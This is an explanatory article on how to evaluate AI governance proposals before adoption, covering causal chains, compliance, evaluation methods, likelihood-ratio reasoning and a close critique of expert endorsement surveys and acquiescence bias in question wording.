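# How to test an AI governance proposal before anyone adopts it

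## What it means to test a rule before it is adopted

AI governance is the laws, standards and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it exists only as proposals, which are rules for AI developers or users that nobody has adopted yet. In the United States, federal and state legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills over the last few years, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026).

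Supporters of a proposal usually offer some evidence that it will work, such as a survey in which experts approved of it, an official estimate of its costs and benefits, or a small trial. But the effect they want to demonstrate has not happened yet. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to evaluating policy, lists questions that officials can still ask at this stage: how they expect the policy to work, whether their assumptions are valid, and whether they can pilot it before full roll-out.

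### What "it will work" asserts

A rule works if it reduces the harm it targets, compared with not having the rule, and its adopters accept the burdens it imposes. Voice-cloning software can imitate a person from a short recording, and fraudsters use it to phone people in a relative's voice and ask for money. Suppose a legislature is considering a rule requiring companies that sell such software to check that a voice's owner has consented before the software copies it. Someone who says this rule will work is predicting that people will lose less money to cloned-voice calls than they would without it, and that the legislature will accept the burden the checks place on companies and their honest customers.

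The comparison with having no rule matters because harms rise and fall for many reasons. Suppose losses drop from $100 million a year to $80 million after the rule takes effect. If banks had also begun to delay suspicious transfers, losses might have dropped to $85 million anyway, and the rule would have reduced them by $5 million, not $20 million. The $85 million is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the rule. Evaluators can't observe it, so they estimate it, where possible, from similar people or places that the rule did not apply to.

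In *Compliance is the Bridge to Better Regulatory Outcomes*, published in The Regulatory Review, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese notes that American air has become much cleaner over fifty years of environmental regulation. But over the same period the economy moved from manufacturing towards services, which would also have cut pollution. A harm can also get worse while a rule is keeping it from getting even worse.

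### The causal chain

Between a rule and its effect lies a causal chain, and a proposal can break at any link. For the voice-cloning rule the links are:

1. **Adoption.** The legislature passes the rule.
2. **Compliance.** Companies install a consent check that meets the rule's requirements.
3. **Changed behaviour.** Fraudsters make fewer calls with cloned voices, because they can no longer get the clones easily.
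4. **Less harm.** People lose less money.

The UK government advises evaluators to write out such a chain and list the reasons each step might fail. In this case, the legislature may exempt small companies. A company may treat a ticked box as proof of consent. Fraudsters may switch to free software from developers who ignore the rule, or steal the same sums by text message without cloned voices.

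Coglianese's own version has three steps (government acts, firms change their behaviour, conditions improve), and he complains that regulators mostly measure government action because it is easy to count. But a year without fines could mean that every firm obeyed or that nobody enforced anything. He thinks compliance is the step regulators most need to understand, and they cannot take it for granted, because estimates of non-compliance with various American environmental rules range from 35 to 60 percent. If the harm persists, the compliance rate also helps regulators tell whether they need better enforcement, because few firms comply, or a different rule, because most do.

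A rule can also change behaviour in ways its drafters did not intend, and among people it never mentions. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the American export controls of October 2022, which barred exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Chipmakers lobbied for different thresholds, foundries and allied countries re-planned their supply, and China answered with controls of its own.

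A chain of steps is less likely to succeed than any single step in it. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this point in a study of a federal programme in Oakland, California. According to the summary on Contemporary Thinkers' *Implementation* page, they calculated that a programme's chance of success falls sharply as the number of required clearances grows, even under near-ideal conditions. If four steps each have an 80 percent chance of succeeding, all four succeed only 41 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that each gets one try, which is too pessimistic for many rules, because a regulator can fine a company that ignores the rule and check again. With a second try at the same odds, each step succeeds 96 percent of the time and all four succeed 85 percent of the time.

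Testing should therefore start with the assumptions that matter most to the outcome and have the weakest evidence behind them, as Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues (2026) advise in *Test and Learn*, an annex to the *Magenta Book*. For the voice-cloning rule, that is probably the assumption that fraudsters will not switch to other software.

### Six methods and the links they observe

An **endorsement survey** is a one-off questionnaire in which researchers ask experts whether they agree with a proposal. The research organisation GovAI ran a well-known one on safety practices for AI companies.

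A **Delphi panel** is a group of experts who answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the early 1950s. Khodyakov (2023) writes in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method* that people often use the panel's consensus as a substitute for empirical evidence when none exists.

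A **regulatory impact assessment** is an official estimate of the costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives, like the one the European Commission published with its draft of the EU AI Act. For the voice-cloning rule, officials would estimate how many companies it covers, what each check costs and how much fraud the rule prevents.

In a **tabletop exercise**, participants discuss an invented scenario while playing the people who would make decisions in it. One team might play a software company, another the regulator and a third a gang of fraudsters looking for a way round the consent check.

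In a **regulatory sandbox**, selected firms test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Three voice-cloning companies might run the consent check for six months while officials track how often it fails and how many honest customers it turns away.

A **pilot programme** is a limited trial of the rule itself, or of a voluntary version of it, before general adoption. One state might impose the consent check for a year and then compare its fraud losses with those of a similar state.

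| Method | What researchers can observe | What they must ask about or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement survey | Whether experts approve | Every link |
| Delphi panel | Whether expert opinions converge | Every link |
| Regulatory impact assessment | Past costs, past harms, the number of firms affected | Compliance, changed behaviour and less harm under the new rule |
| Tabletop exercise | What people choose while playing a role | Whether real firms, officials and criminals would choose the same |
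| Regulatory sandbox | Compliance by the selected firms | Compliance by other firms; usually any fall in harm |
| Pilot programme | Compliance and behaviour in the trial; harm too, if the trial is large and long enough | Whether the full rule would have the same effect |

Expert opinion can be useful even though it does not directly test any link between a rule and its effects. An expert may know a great deal about how companies reacted to similar rules. But a survey reports only the expert's verdict, so a reader cannot tell whether the expert was thinking of compliance, fraud or neither.

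Impact assessments are harder to classify. Susan Dudley, a regulation specialist at George Washington University, says the people who write them hypothesise the causal links between an action and its outcome. An assessment therefore covers the whole causal chain, but the later links are forecasts. Its baseline serves as the counterfactual, and one of the ten tips in the *Consumer’s Guide to Regulatory Impact Analysis* is to check whether that baseline is reasonable.

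Researchers have also begun to simulate reactions to a rule by having language models play companies and governments. The results can look convincing without being accurate. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies of simulated behaviour, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone. They instead compare predictions with the historical record. They collected 1,233 laws and other policy documents, and score a model separately on predicting whether a measure passed, whom it affected, and whether it helped or hurt them. A model they trained further on past records predicted those effects best, and using several interacting simulated actors did not improve on it.

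### External validity and three biases

A result has external validity if it holds outside the setting in which researchers found it. Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, writes that most clinical trials enrol carefully diagnosed patients who are likely to follow the treatment, and doctors who are likely to follow the protocol. A treatment that fails under those conditions will surely fail elsewhere, but one that succeeds may still disappoint in an ordinary clinic. In one trial Haynes discusses, which tested help for depressed elderly people in residential care, the family doctors hardly improved their prescribing, many patients refused to take part or dropped out, and the benefit was barely detectable.

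A pilot can also make a rule look less effective than it would be nationwide. If only one state requires consent checks, fraudsters can buy their software in another state and phone victims anywhere. Losses in the two states would then be similar even if a national rule would have helped. Evaluators call this contamination, and it is why the UK government recommends keeping the group that receives a policy well apart from the group that does not.

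One of three biases that recur across the methods is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. A respondent shows it by agreeing that voice-cloning companies should always check consent and, a page later, that the companies should decide for themselves whether to check.

A selection effect is a distortion caused by differences between the people, firms or places in a study and those the rule will cover. For example, companies that volunteer for a sandbox may be the ones that already check consent.

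A sponsor effect is the tendency of a study's findings to favour whoever paid for or commissioned it. It can occur without dishonesty, since a sponsor can influence the result by choosing the question or the baseline. Regulators face a related problem with outside evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on American AI policy, describes "information capture", in which regulated companies submit so much technical material that they steer the regulator's decisions.

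### How far a result should move a reader

Good news about a proposal is strong evidence only if it would have been unlikely for a bad proposal. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of a test result if the rule works, divided by the probability of the same result if it does not. To use it, a reader starts with a prior, the probability they gave the rule before seeing the result, and converts it to odds:

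new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader thinks a proposal has a 40 percent chance of working, which is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Experts then endorse it. Suppose experts endorse 95 percent of rules that work and 85 percent of rules that do not, because most proposals sound sensible and have respectable aims. The likelihood ratio is 95/85, or about 1.12, so the endorsement raises the odds to 0.75 and the probability to about 43 percent. Suppose instead that the reader sees a successful pilot, and that pilots succeed for 80 percent of rules that work and 20 percent of rules that do not. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so the pilot raises the odds to 2.67 and the probability to about 73 percent.

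The same sum is easier to follow with 100 proposals, of which 40 work.

| Result | Among the 40 that work | Among the 60 that do not | Chance that a rule with this result works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts endorse | 38 | 51 | 43% |
| Experts do not endorse | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Pilot succeeds | 32 | 12 | 73% |
| Pilot fails | 8 | 48 | 14% |

A refusal to endorse is much more informative than an endorsement, because good rules rarely receive one. But only 11 proposals in 100 are refused, so most surveys of this kind will barely change a reader's estimate. A reader who sees both an endorsement and a successful pilot may multiply the two likelihood ratios, which gives a 75 percent probability that the rule works. This is valid only if the two results are independent once one knows whether the rule works, so five surveys of the same experts should not be counted as five separate pieces of evidence.

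The biases make good results more common for bad rules. If only the most conscientious companies join a pilot, it might succeed for 60 percent of the rules that do not work instead of 20 percent. The ratio of the success rate for rules that work to the rate for rules that do not then drops from 4 to 1.33, and a successful pilot raises the reader's estimate of the probability that the rule works from 40 percent to only 47 percent.

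Nobody knows these probabilities exactly for a real proposal, and a motivated reader can choose ones that support the conclusion they want. *Bayesian confidence updating*, a note by the evaluation consultancy Itad, describes a partial remedy. Itad's evaluators write down both probabilities before they collect any evidence, so that their hopes for the result cannot influence the numbers.

### Four questions that people run together

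"Is this a good proposal?" can mean at least four things. Is the rule desirable, meaning that people want its aim and can accept its means? Is it feasible, meaning that companies and regulators can carry it out? Is it effective, meaning that there would be less harm with the rule than without it? And do its benefits justify its burdens?

The answers can differ. Someone might think consent checks are desirable but learn that no company can reliably tell a genuine consent recording from a cloned one. The checks might be feasible but have no effect on fraud, or prevent a little fraud at enormous expense. They might even work, by the definition above, and still seem undesirable to some people because companies would have to store recordings of everyone's voice.

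Evaluators have separated these questions in various ways. Haynes, following the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane, asks whether a treatment can work under ideal circumstances, whether it works in usual practice, and whether it is worth the resources. Delphi researchers often have panellists rank the desirability of goals and the feasibility of policy options separately, according to Sustainability Methods, an online guide to research methods. An endorsement survey that asks only "do you agree?" about each proposal combines all four questions in one answer.

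Carvão and colleagues built a tool that scores how strongly a policy text reflects five goals, including national security, civil and human rights, and safety. They state that it does not assess whether a policy is effective or desirable. A bill with a high safety score is largely about safety, but it might not make anyone safer.

How sure a legislature should be that a rule will work before adopting it depends on the rule's costs and benefits. Suppose that a rule costs the same whether or not it succeeds, and brings no benefit if it fails. At a 43 percent chance of success, the benefit of success must be more than 2.3 times the cost for the rule to be worthwhile on average. At 73 percent, 1.4 times is enough. A low-cost rule against a grave harm can therefore be worth adopting even when the evidence that it will work is weak.

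In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn against demanding too much evidence before regulating. They argue that calls for more evidence delayed regulation and protected industry in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which covers rules for the most capable AI models, counts historical comparison, modelling and simulation as legitimate evidence alongside observed harms. Neither argument makes a weak test stronger. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks.

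## Surveys that ask experts whether they endorse a proposal

The best-known endorsement survey in AI governance is the one GovAI ran in the spring of 2023. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among these "AGI labs". They hoped that evidence of agreement would help labs settle on best practices, which could later be incorporated into technical standards and then into law.

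### The GovAI survey

To decide whom to invite, the researchers first picked sectors (labs, academia, civil society, and a mixed group that included government and consulting firms), then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation. Finally, they added some experts from outside those organisations. They judged expertise by people's publications and jobs, and also considered who was available and willing to take part. They invited 92 people, and 51 (55 percent) replied.

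Respondents saw 50 statements about what labs should do, such as "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." The researchers drew the statements from labs' current and planned practices, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale, from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree", or answered "I don't know". They had to answer 30 statements and could skip the other 20. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which is about 13 seconds for each of the 50 statements if none of that time went to reading the definitions at the start.

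All 50 statements had a positive mean rating. On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with each statement, and 4.5 percent of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. Agreement reached 98 percent for third-party audits and for six other practices, including red teaming, in which a lab commissions outsiders to attack a model to find its weaknesses. The least popular statement was that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model. It had a mean of 0.4, with about 42 percent of respondents agreeing, 13 percent disagreeing, and the rest neutral or unsure.

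Lab staff agreed most, with a mean rating of 1.54 across all statements, against 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. The researchers suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. But many of the statements described what labs were already doing or had announced. One of two reviewers who assessed the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, suggested that lab staff may therefore have been approving of their own employers' policies. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both reviewers rated the paper highly, and they disclose a minor conflict of interest in that second review.

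The gap between sectors is also less certain than it looks. The researchers pooled all the ratings for their statistical test, so each person's 40 or 50 answers counted as separate pieces of evidence, although the comparison included only 25 lab staff and 13 academics. When they compared the sectors statement by statement, they found no significant differences. One of the wider gaps also runs the other way, since lab staff gave a mean of 0.5 to the statement that labs should notify the state before deploying a powerful model, and academics gave it 1.5.

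### Why it cannot rank proposals

Readers learn very little about which practices would work from a survey that almost every practice passes. Suppose that 20 of the 50 practices would reduce harm at an acceptable cost and 30 would not. Before seeing the survey, a reader gives any one practice a 40 percent chance of working. A majority of respondents endorsed 49 of the 50. Even if the one that failed was among the 30 bad practices, only 20 of the 49 endorsed practices work, or 41 percent. The likelihood ratio of an endorsement is therefore at most 1.03.

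The mean scores give a little more information than a pass or fail. But more than 20 statements had means between 1.5 and 1.9, and 51 people are too few to separate them reliably. The wording also affected the scores. A statement about enterprise risk management, which means managing risks across a whole organisation under one framework, scored 1.0, and a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know". A similarly phrased statement about information security standards scored 1.5. The researchers suspect that many respondents had never heard of the frameworks in the first statement. Some of the agreement may also be acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which experimenters have measured by changing how they word a question.

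Respondents also didn't have to make trade-offs. A lab that can afford only five safety practices learns little about which to choose from people who agree with nearly all 50. In *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), the other Unjournal reviewer warned against treating abstract agreement as a sign of what would happen in practice, and asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed product releases.

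Schuett and colleagues expected this complaint. They suspect that fewer people would have agreed if the statements had specified exactly how to carry out each practice. But they call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug" because others can build on a broadly supported practice by making it concrete and writing it into standards or regulations.

That defence is fair for a survey meant to start a discussion. The results make it implausible that specialists in AGI safety think outside audits are a bad idea, and they show where specialists hesitate, for example over telling rival labs about a coming release. But whether an audit rule works depends on the missing details of who the auditors are, what they can see, and what happens to a model that fails.

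Three days before a survey on best practices for AI labs closed, 21 of the people invited to take it met the researchers online to discuss what stood in the way of those practices. The obstacles they named included a lack of suitable criteria for audits, pressure on labs to race one another, and the worry that a lab's own disclosures about risk could become evidence in lawsuits against it. Because of such obstacles, labs might not comply, or compliance might change little. A person can have all of these worries and still strongly agree that labs should commission audits.

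The researchers list further limits. They did not ask respondents why they agreed or specify when labs should adopt the practices, so one respondent may have been thinking of the next year and another of the time just before AGI. Readers of a short summary would not learn about these limits. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, which presents the results on GovAI's blog, opens by reporting "overwhelming support" for many of the practices.

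### Asking whether a measure would reduce harm

Someone can agree that labs should do something without predicting that it would reduce harm. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked for the prediction. They gave 76 experts a list of 27 measures for companies that make the largest general-purpose AI models. For each measure, the experts said how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce each of four risks drawn from the EU AI Act:

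- disruption of critical sectors such as digital infrastructure
- damage to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- harmful bias and discrimination

Experts could also mark a measure "not feasible" if they thought the science behind it was too immature. They then picked the ten measures they thought would reduce the risks most in combination.

The researchers told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The question therefore assumes the first two links of the causal chain, adoption and compliance, and covers only the later ones. This makes the answers easier to interpret than answers to "should labs do this?", but they describe how a measure would work under favourable conditions. Several respondents commented that the effect depended on some large "ifs",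 and Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may overestimate the practical impact of some measures. They also warn against treating agreement as endorsement, because they did not ask fully about costs and a respondent could believe that a measure would reduce a risk and still oppose it.

Agreement was lower than in the GovAI survey and varied more. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 percent of respondents agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. The range was 62 to 87 percent for third-party audits before deployment, and 51 to 78 percent for thresholds of intolerable risk that would force a company to stop. Few respondents thought the measures were infeasible, with a high of 9 percent for checks on customers' identities.

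The lists of ten are more useful for ranking. If everyone had picked at random, each measure would have appeared on 37 percent of the lists. Almost two-thirds of respondents included third-party audits, far more than chance would produce. The evidence for some other measures is weaker. Uuk and colleagues recommend eight measures partly because more than 40 percent of respondents chose each one, but with only 76 respondents, 40 percent is hardly distinguishable from 37 percent.

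Some measures that did well in the GovAI survey did worse here. Nobody in the GovAI survey disagreed that labs should check who their customers are before letting them use powerful models, or that a significant fraction of lab staff should work on safety rather than on making models more capable. Uuk's respondents rated customer checks relatively low for effectiveness and called them infeasible more often than any other measure. They also thought that investment in safety staff would be less effective without independent oversight. The respondents were different, so the change of question may not fully explain these results, but they are what one would expect if people approve of many measures that they doubt will achieve much.

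### Offering rival answers

Researchers can also separate proposals by asking experts to rate several incompatible answers to one question. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD's AI policy arm, did this for some of its questions. It uses "threshold" to mean a point above which an AI system needs extra precautions, such as an amount of computing power used in training, a dangerous capability or an estimated probability of harm. The researchers invited 379 experts in the autumn of 2024, of whom 166 took part and 116 finished. Respondents rated 98 statements on the same scale from −2 to 2 that GovAI had used.

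This time the means ran from 1.56 down to −1.43. Respondents rejected having AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and having companies set them now and governments later (−1.03). They mildly opposed having governments set them alone (−0.42), were neutral about governments and companies setting them together (−0.03), and favoured panels of stakeholders (1.08). An expert can't consistently agree with all of these options, so the answers do rank them.

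Other statements had the same weakness as the 2023 ones. Among the most popular were that thresholds should be verifiable by outsiders, future-proof and enforceable, and it is hard to imagine anyone arguing against the last of these. The researchers also concede that they never asked whether thresholds are an appropriate tool, and so may have implied that they are. In their written comments, some respondents questioned whether thresholds were appropriate.

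Most of the statements are about how to design thresholds, not whether thresholds would reduce harm. The answers closest to a forecast are about how thresholds might fail. Respondents expected conflicts of interest to affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and companies to play down risks to stay below them (1.44). These predictions about compliance are more useful to a legislator than knowing that experts like enforceable rules.

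| Survey | Took part | Items | What respondents judged | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 51 of 92 invited | 50 practices | Whether labs should adopt the practice | Means from 0.4 to 1.9 |
| Uuk and colleagues, 2024 | 76 of 303 invited | 27 measures, four risks | Whether the measure would reduce the risk if companies carried it out well | 51 to 91 percent agreement for the eight recommended measures |
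| Schuett and colleagues, 2025 | 166 of 379 invited | 98 statements | Mostly how to design thresholds and who should set them | Means from −1.43 to 1.56 |

Experts are willing to reject a proposal when it is restrictive enough. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed about 250 AI researchers and a larger sample of the public about AI that might have experiences of its own. The AI researchers opposed a government ban on such systems (mean −0.91) and were almost evenly split on whether governments should regulate now (−0.10). They supported developers putting safeguards in place now (0.79) and strongly opposed doing nothing (−1.17). The public was much more in favor of regulating now (0.81). A legislator can learn more from these answers than from 50 positive means, because they show how far the researchers are willing to go.

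Several newer surveys did not ask experts which governance measures would work. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists scored research directions in AI reliability and security separately for importance and tractability, which produced a ranking of research projects, not rules. A Delphi study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered the severity of risks and who should deal with them, but not which measures would reduce them. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expect by 2035, and only 5 percent thought that domestic institutions would keep pace with AI. That forecast concerns adoption and enforcement, which endorsement surveys usually skip, but it does not address any particular rule.

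*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported the most recent survey in November. More than half of the AI researchers who answered favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is important evidence of what researchers want, but a rule to achieve it would have to bind companies in several countries, and a person can favour a slowdown without believing that any such rule would hold.

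### Who gets asked and who replies

The GovAI survey and the Uuk survey used purposive samples, which means that the researchers picked people they considered relevant instead of drawing names at random. This is hard to avoid because there is no complete register of AI governance experts, but it makes the result depend on whom the researchers know. Schuett and colleagues say that their list was probably biased towards experts they already knew, and that it leaned strongly towards people with a record in AGI safety. The Unjournal's first reviewer also said that the sample may contain too many safety-minded people. Uuk and colleagues found their experts through academic papers, recommendations from colleagues and their own professional networks.

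Schuett and colleagues reply that the field is small and that their 92 invitees include a large share of its leading experts. If so, the survey may describe the field's opinion quite well. But the people best able to predict whether a rule would work may be outside the field. For example, someone who has run incident reporting in aviation may know more about how companies respond to a reporting rule than someone who has written about AGI. Schuett and colleagues suggest that future surveys include safety engineers and experts from aviation and nuclear power.

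Those who reply may also differ from those who don't, and a worst-case calculation shows how much this could matter. In the GovAI survey, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed with third-party audits. If all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed, 54 percent of the invitees would still have been in favour. That worst case is very unlikely, so non-response can't explain the support for audits. The same calculation is much less reassuring for Uuk's survey, because only a quarter of the 303 invitees finished it. At most 87 percent of respondents, or about 66 people, agreed with audits for any one risk, which is only 22 percent of the invitees.

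About 6 of the 52 people invited from industry answered Uuk's survey, or 12 percent, compared with 28 percent of those from universities and non-profit organisations. People from industry therefore made up 17.2 percent of the invitees but 7.9 percent of the respondents. The survey was long and went out in August, and 29 people started it without finishing. Uuk and colleagues note that, with so few respondents from industry, they may have missed practical knowledge about feasibility. The engineers who would have to carry out a measure are the people most likely to know that it can't be done, so the respondents' near-unanimous judgment that the measures are all feasible deserves some suspicion.

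The thresholds survey shows how much the mix of respondents can change a result. Respondents rated a statement that there should be separate thresholds for open models, which anyone can download and run. Those from the private sector tended to disagree (−0.42) and everyone else tended to agree (0.52). About a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector were from the private sector, and the average with that mix is about 0.3, a mild endorsement. If half had been from the private sector, the average would have been about 0.05, which is effectively no endorsement. Neither mix is the correct one, so the separate figures for each group are much more useful to a policymaker than the combined average.

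The samples and questionnaires also overlap, so the surveys are not independent evidence. One of the GovAI survey's authors helped write Uuk's survey, another responded to it, and Schuett, the GovAI survey's lead author, reviewed the draft. Uuk and colleagues list the GovAI survey as a source for 15 of their 27 measures. At least three people answered both questionnaires, judging by the respondents who agreed to be named. Schuett was later the lead author of the thresholds survey as well. None of this is improper, and the same names are likely to recur in a small field.

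## How the wording of a question produces agreement

Most of those surveys asked experts how much they agreed with a statement. Researchers like this format because the same scale works for any topic. But it also produces some agreement through acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

### Why people agree

*Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999), a review of what psychologists know about questionnaires, gives three explanations for why people tend to agree with survey statements. Some people are agreeable by temperament, and agreeing is more polite than disagreeing. Some assume that the researcher believes the statement, and defer. Others are saving effort. To answer carefully, a person has to search their memory for reasons on both sides. Most people start with reasons to agree, and someone who is tired or unsure may stop there.

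Krosnick thinks the effort explanation fits the evidence best. People acquiesce more when a question is hard, when they are tired, and when an interviewer phones instead of visiting. About half the studies that looked for a link with low social status found one. But the effort explanation has a problem too, because people who care little about a topic don't acquiesce more than people who care a lot. In *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, an interview published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, the political scientist Molly Roberts says that nobody knows the exact cause and that it is probably a combination.

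### Giving random halves opposite statements

To measure acquiescence, researchers randomly split a sample and give the two halves opposite versions of a statement. One half might see "companies should have to check consent before copying a voice" and the other "companies should be free to copy a voice without checking consent". If nobody acquiesces, the share who agree with the first statement will match the share who disagree with the second, apart from chance differences.

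More people usually agree with a statement than disagree with its opposite. Across ten studies in Krosnick's review, an average of 52 percent agreed with a statement and 42 percent disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies that compared a statement with its reversal, 22 percent of people contradicted themselves by agreeing with both, and 10 percent disagreed with both. In eight others, the share of people who agreed with a view was 14 percentage points higher than the share who chose it when researchers offered an alternative.

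Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), tested opposite wordings of 53 questions about political rumours and facts in six surveys in the United States and China. For all but one question, the original wording gave a higher estimate of belief than the reversed wording. For example, 64 percent agreed that the FBI director had told Congress about new Hillary Clinton emails shortly before the 2016 election. When the statement said he had not, only 22 percent disagreed.

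Hill and Roberts correct for the bias by assuming that the two wordings push answers equally far in opposite directions. Under that assumption, the best estimate for the FBI question is 43 percent, halfway between the two results, and the original wording inflated agreement by about half. Across their surveys, they estimate that the bias inflated results by up to 50 percent.

Other researchers later noticed that the survey company had entered an education level of −3105 for 14 people whose education was unknown, and that the analysis had treated this as a real number. Without those 14 people, the link between education and acquiescence reversed, and the most educated respondents appeared to acquiesce most. Hill and Roberts published a correction and stood by their main results.

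That reversal would be worrying for surveys of experts, most of whom have advanced degrees. But *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a follow-up by the researchers who found the error, traced it to bad respondents. They repeated the experiment in August 2025 on the original survey platform and on a panel with better checks on its members. On the original platform, the two wordings gave answers 12 points apart on average, and the gap was widest among people who said they had postgraduate degrees. On the better panel, the gap was 5 points and was unrelated to education. The bad respondents were probably people who click through surveys for money and invent their qualifications. Attention checks, questions meant to catch people who aren't reading, did not fully solve the problem.

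So the bias seems real but smaller among people who read the questions. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) compared several samples and topics and found that the size of the bias also depends on the respondents and the topic.

### Leading questions

YouGov, a polling company, has tested both acquiescence and leading wording on the British public. In one experiment it asked random thirds of a sample about government help for Ukraine:

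- 22 percent agreed that the government was not doing enough.
- 24 percent agreed when the question asked whether they agreed "or disagree".
- 17 percent chose "too little" when the alternatives were "too much" and "about the right amount".

Adding "or disagree" made no real difference. Replacing the scale with three substantive answers did.

YouGov's other experiment asked about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights, which it chose because the subject is complicated and few people have firm views on it. On a neutral question, 20 percent wanted to leave and 48 percent wanted to stay. But 38 percent agreed with a statement that gave control of the borders as a reason for leaving, and 61 percent agreed with one that gave legal protection of rights as a reason for staying.

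YouGov concluded that supplying a reason distorts answers more than the agree/disagree scale does. That is probably right, but the two experiments covered different subjects, and people may have been harder to sway on Ukraine. Most AI governance proposals are more like the Convention, since they are technical and unfamiliar to the public.

Wording made little difference when YouGov asked about pausing AI development in April 2023. More than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing some large AI systems. YouGov randomly assigned each of 1,000 American adults one of three questions. Support for a pause was 57 percent when the question gave no arguments, 61 percent when it cited the signatories' fears, and 60 percent when it also cited critics who thought the letter overstated the risks.

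This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about 330 people saw each version, so chance could produce a gap of about 7 points, and the test could easily have missed a modest effect. All three versions also asked whether people would "support or oppose" a pause, so YouGov tested the effect of one-sided information, not the agree/disagree format. Timing may have mattered more than wording. A poll earlier that month, just after the letter came out, used the second version and found 69 percent support.

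### Does the format spoil the data?

Some researchers think the worry about agree/disagree questions is exaggerated. *Much ado about acquiescence* (Lelkes and Weiss, 2015) used the 2012 American National Election Study to compare agree/disagree questions about political efficacy (people's sense that they can influence politics) with questions whose answer options were tailored to the subject. The tailored questions were no more reliable or valid, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. Lelkes and Weiss conclude that either the agree/disagree format does little damage or the tailored format doesn't repair it.

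Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, found the opposite in experiments across Europe. They scored questions from 0 to 1 on how much of the answer reflected the person's opinion rather than random error or habits in using the scale. On immigration, direct questions, such as how many people a country should admit, scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on average, while agree/disagree versions scored between 0.44 and 0.51. Krosnick co-wrote the paper, so it doesn't confirm his review wholly independently. A small experiment at the University of Wisconsin's survey centre (UWSC) randomly gave 64 people one format or the other. Its researchers describe the evidence for direct questions as more mixed than one might expect.

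Much of this dispute is irrelevant to endorsement surveys. Reliability and validity in these studies concern whether a question correctly ranks people from those who favour something most to those who favour it least. If everyone moved one step towards "agree", the ranking would stay the same, but the level of agreement, which supporters of a proposal quote, would rise.

Automatic agreement makes an endorsement weaker evidence that a rule works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert who thinks carefully endorses 80 percent of the rules that work and 50 percent of those that don't. An endorsement is then 1.6 times as likely for a rule that works. If the expert instead agrees automatically with a third of the statements, the expert endorses 87 percent of the rules that work and 67 percent of those that don't, and the ratio drops to 1.3. A disagreement is as informative as before, because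 the expert never disagrees automatically. It is still 0.4 times as likely for a rule that works as for one that doesn't. A reader of an agree/disagree survey should therefore look most closely at the statements that people reject.

### Rating five remedies, then ranking them

People can also approve of everything on a list without acquiescence, by rating generously. In *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked experts to rate how effective each of five remedies would be on a seven-point scale, and then to rank the five from most to least effective. They contacted 454 people who had recently worked on the subject and received 54 answers between July 2025 and March 2026.

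| Remedy | Mean rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Government regulation | 5.24 |
| Digital watermarking | 5.20 |
| Media literacy | 5.07 |
| Platform enforcement | 4.91 |
| Technical detection | 4.57 |

Between 63 and 74 percent of the experts rated each of the five remedies 5 or higher. An advocate for any one of them could truthfully report, from the ratings alone, that most experts think it would be effective.

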